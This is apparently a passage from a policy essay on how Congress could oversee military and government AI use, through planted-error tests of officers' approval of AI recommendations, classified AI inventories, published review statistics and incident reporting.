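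If officers reject only one recommendation in a thousand, either the software is very accurate or they aren't checking it properly. The Pentagon could find out which in training exercises by adding recommendations it knows to be wrong. If officers approve 30 of 100 planted mistakes, having a human "in the loop" is a much weaker check than it sounds.

The Pentagon could also send Congress a classified inventory of its AI uses, with public totals for each category. The inventory should include systems that officials decided not to treat as autonomous weapons, along with the officials' reasons. As with the covert action exception, these decisions most need review by someone else. Both the defence and the intelligence committees should receive the inventory, so that moving a program from the military to an intelligence agency doesn't hide it from the members who were following it.

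De Mooy proposes that the government publish yearly figures for Executive Order 14409 on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, and that it give prompt notice whenever it restricts a model. Congress could add a classified briefing on the threshold for review and every change to it. Otherwise, officials could raise the threshold until few models qualified, and the drop in reviews would make it look as though risk had fallen.

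Another bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after it receives a report of a serious incident. This would help with commercial models, but Commerce might never learn of an accident on a classified military network. Congress would need to impose a separate reporting duty on the Pentagon.

Reporting works only if members of Congress read the reports, and they often missed the Pentagon's briefings before the ambush in Niger. Members who do read a classified report can't freely discuss it in public, so voters may never learn that something in it worried a member. That is a good reason to publish the totals. If the number of targeting systems doubled in a year, journalists and voters could ask why without knowing where the military used the systems.
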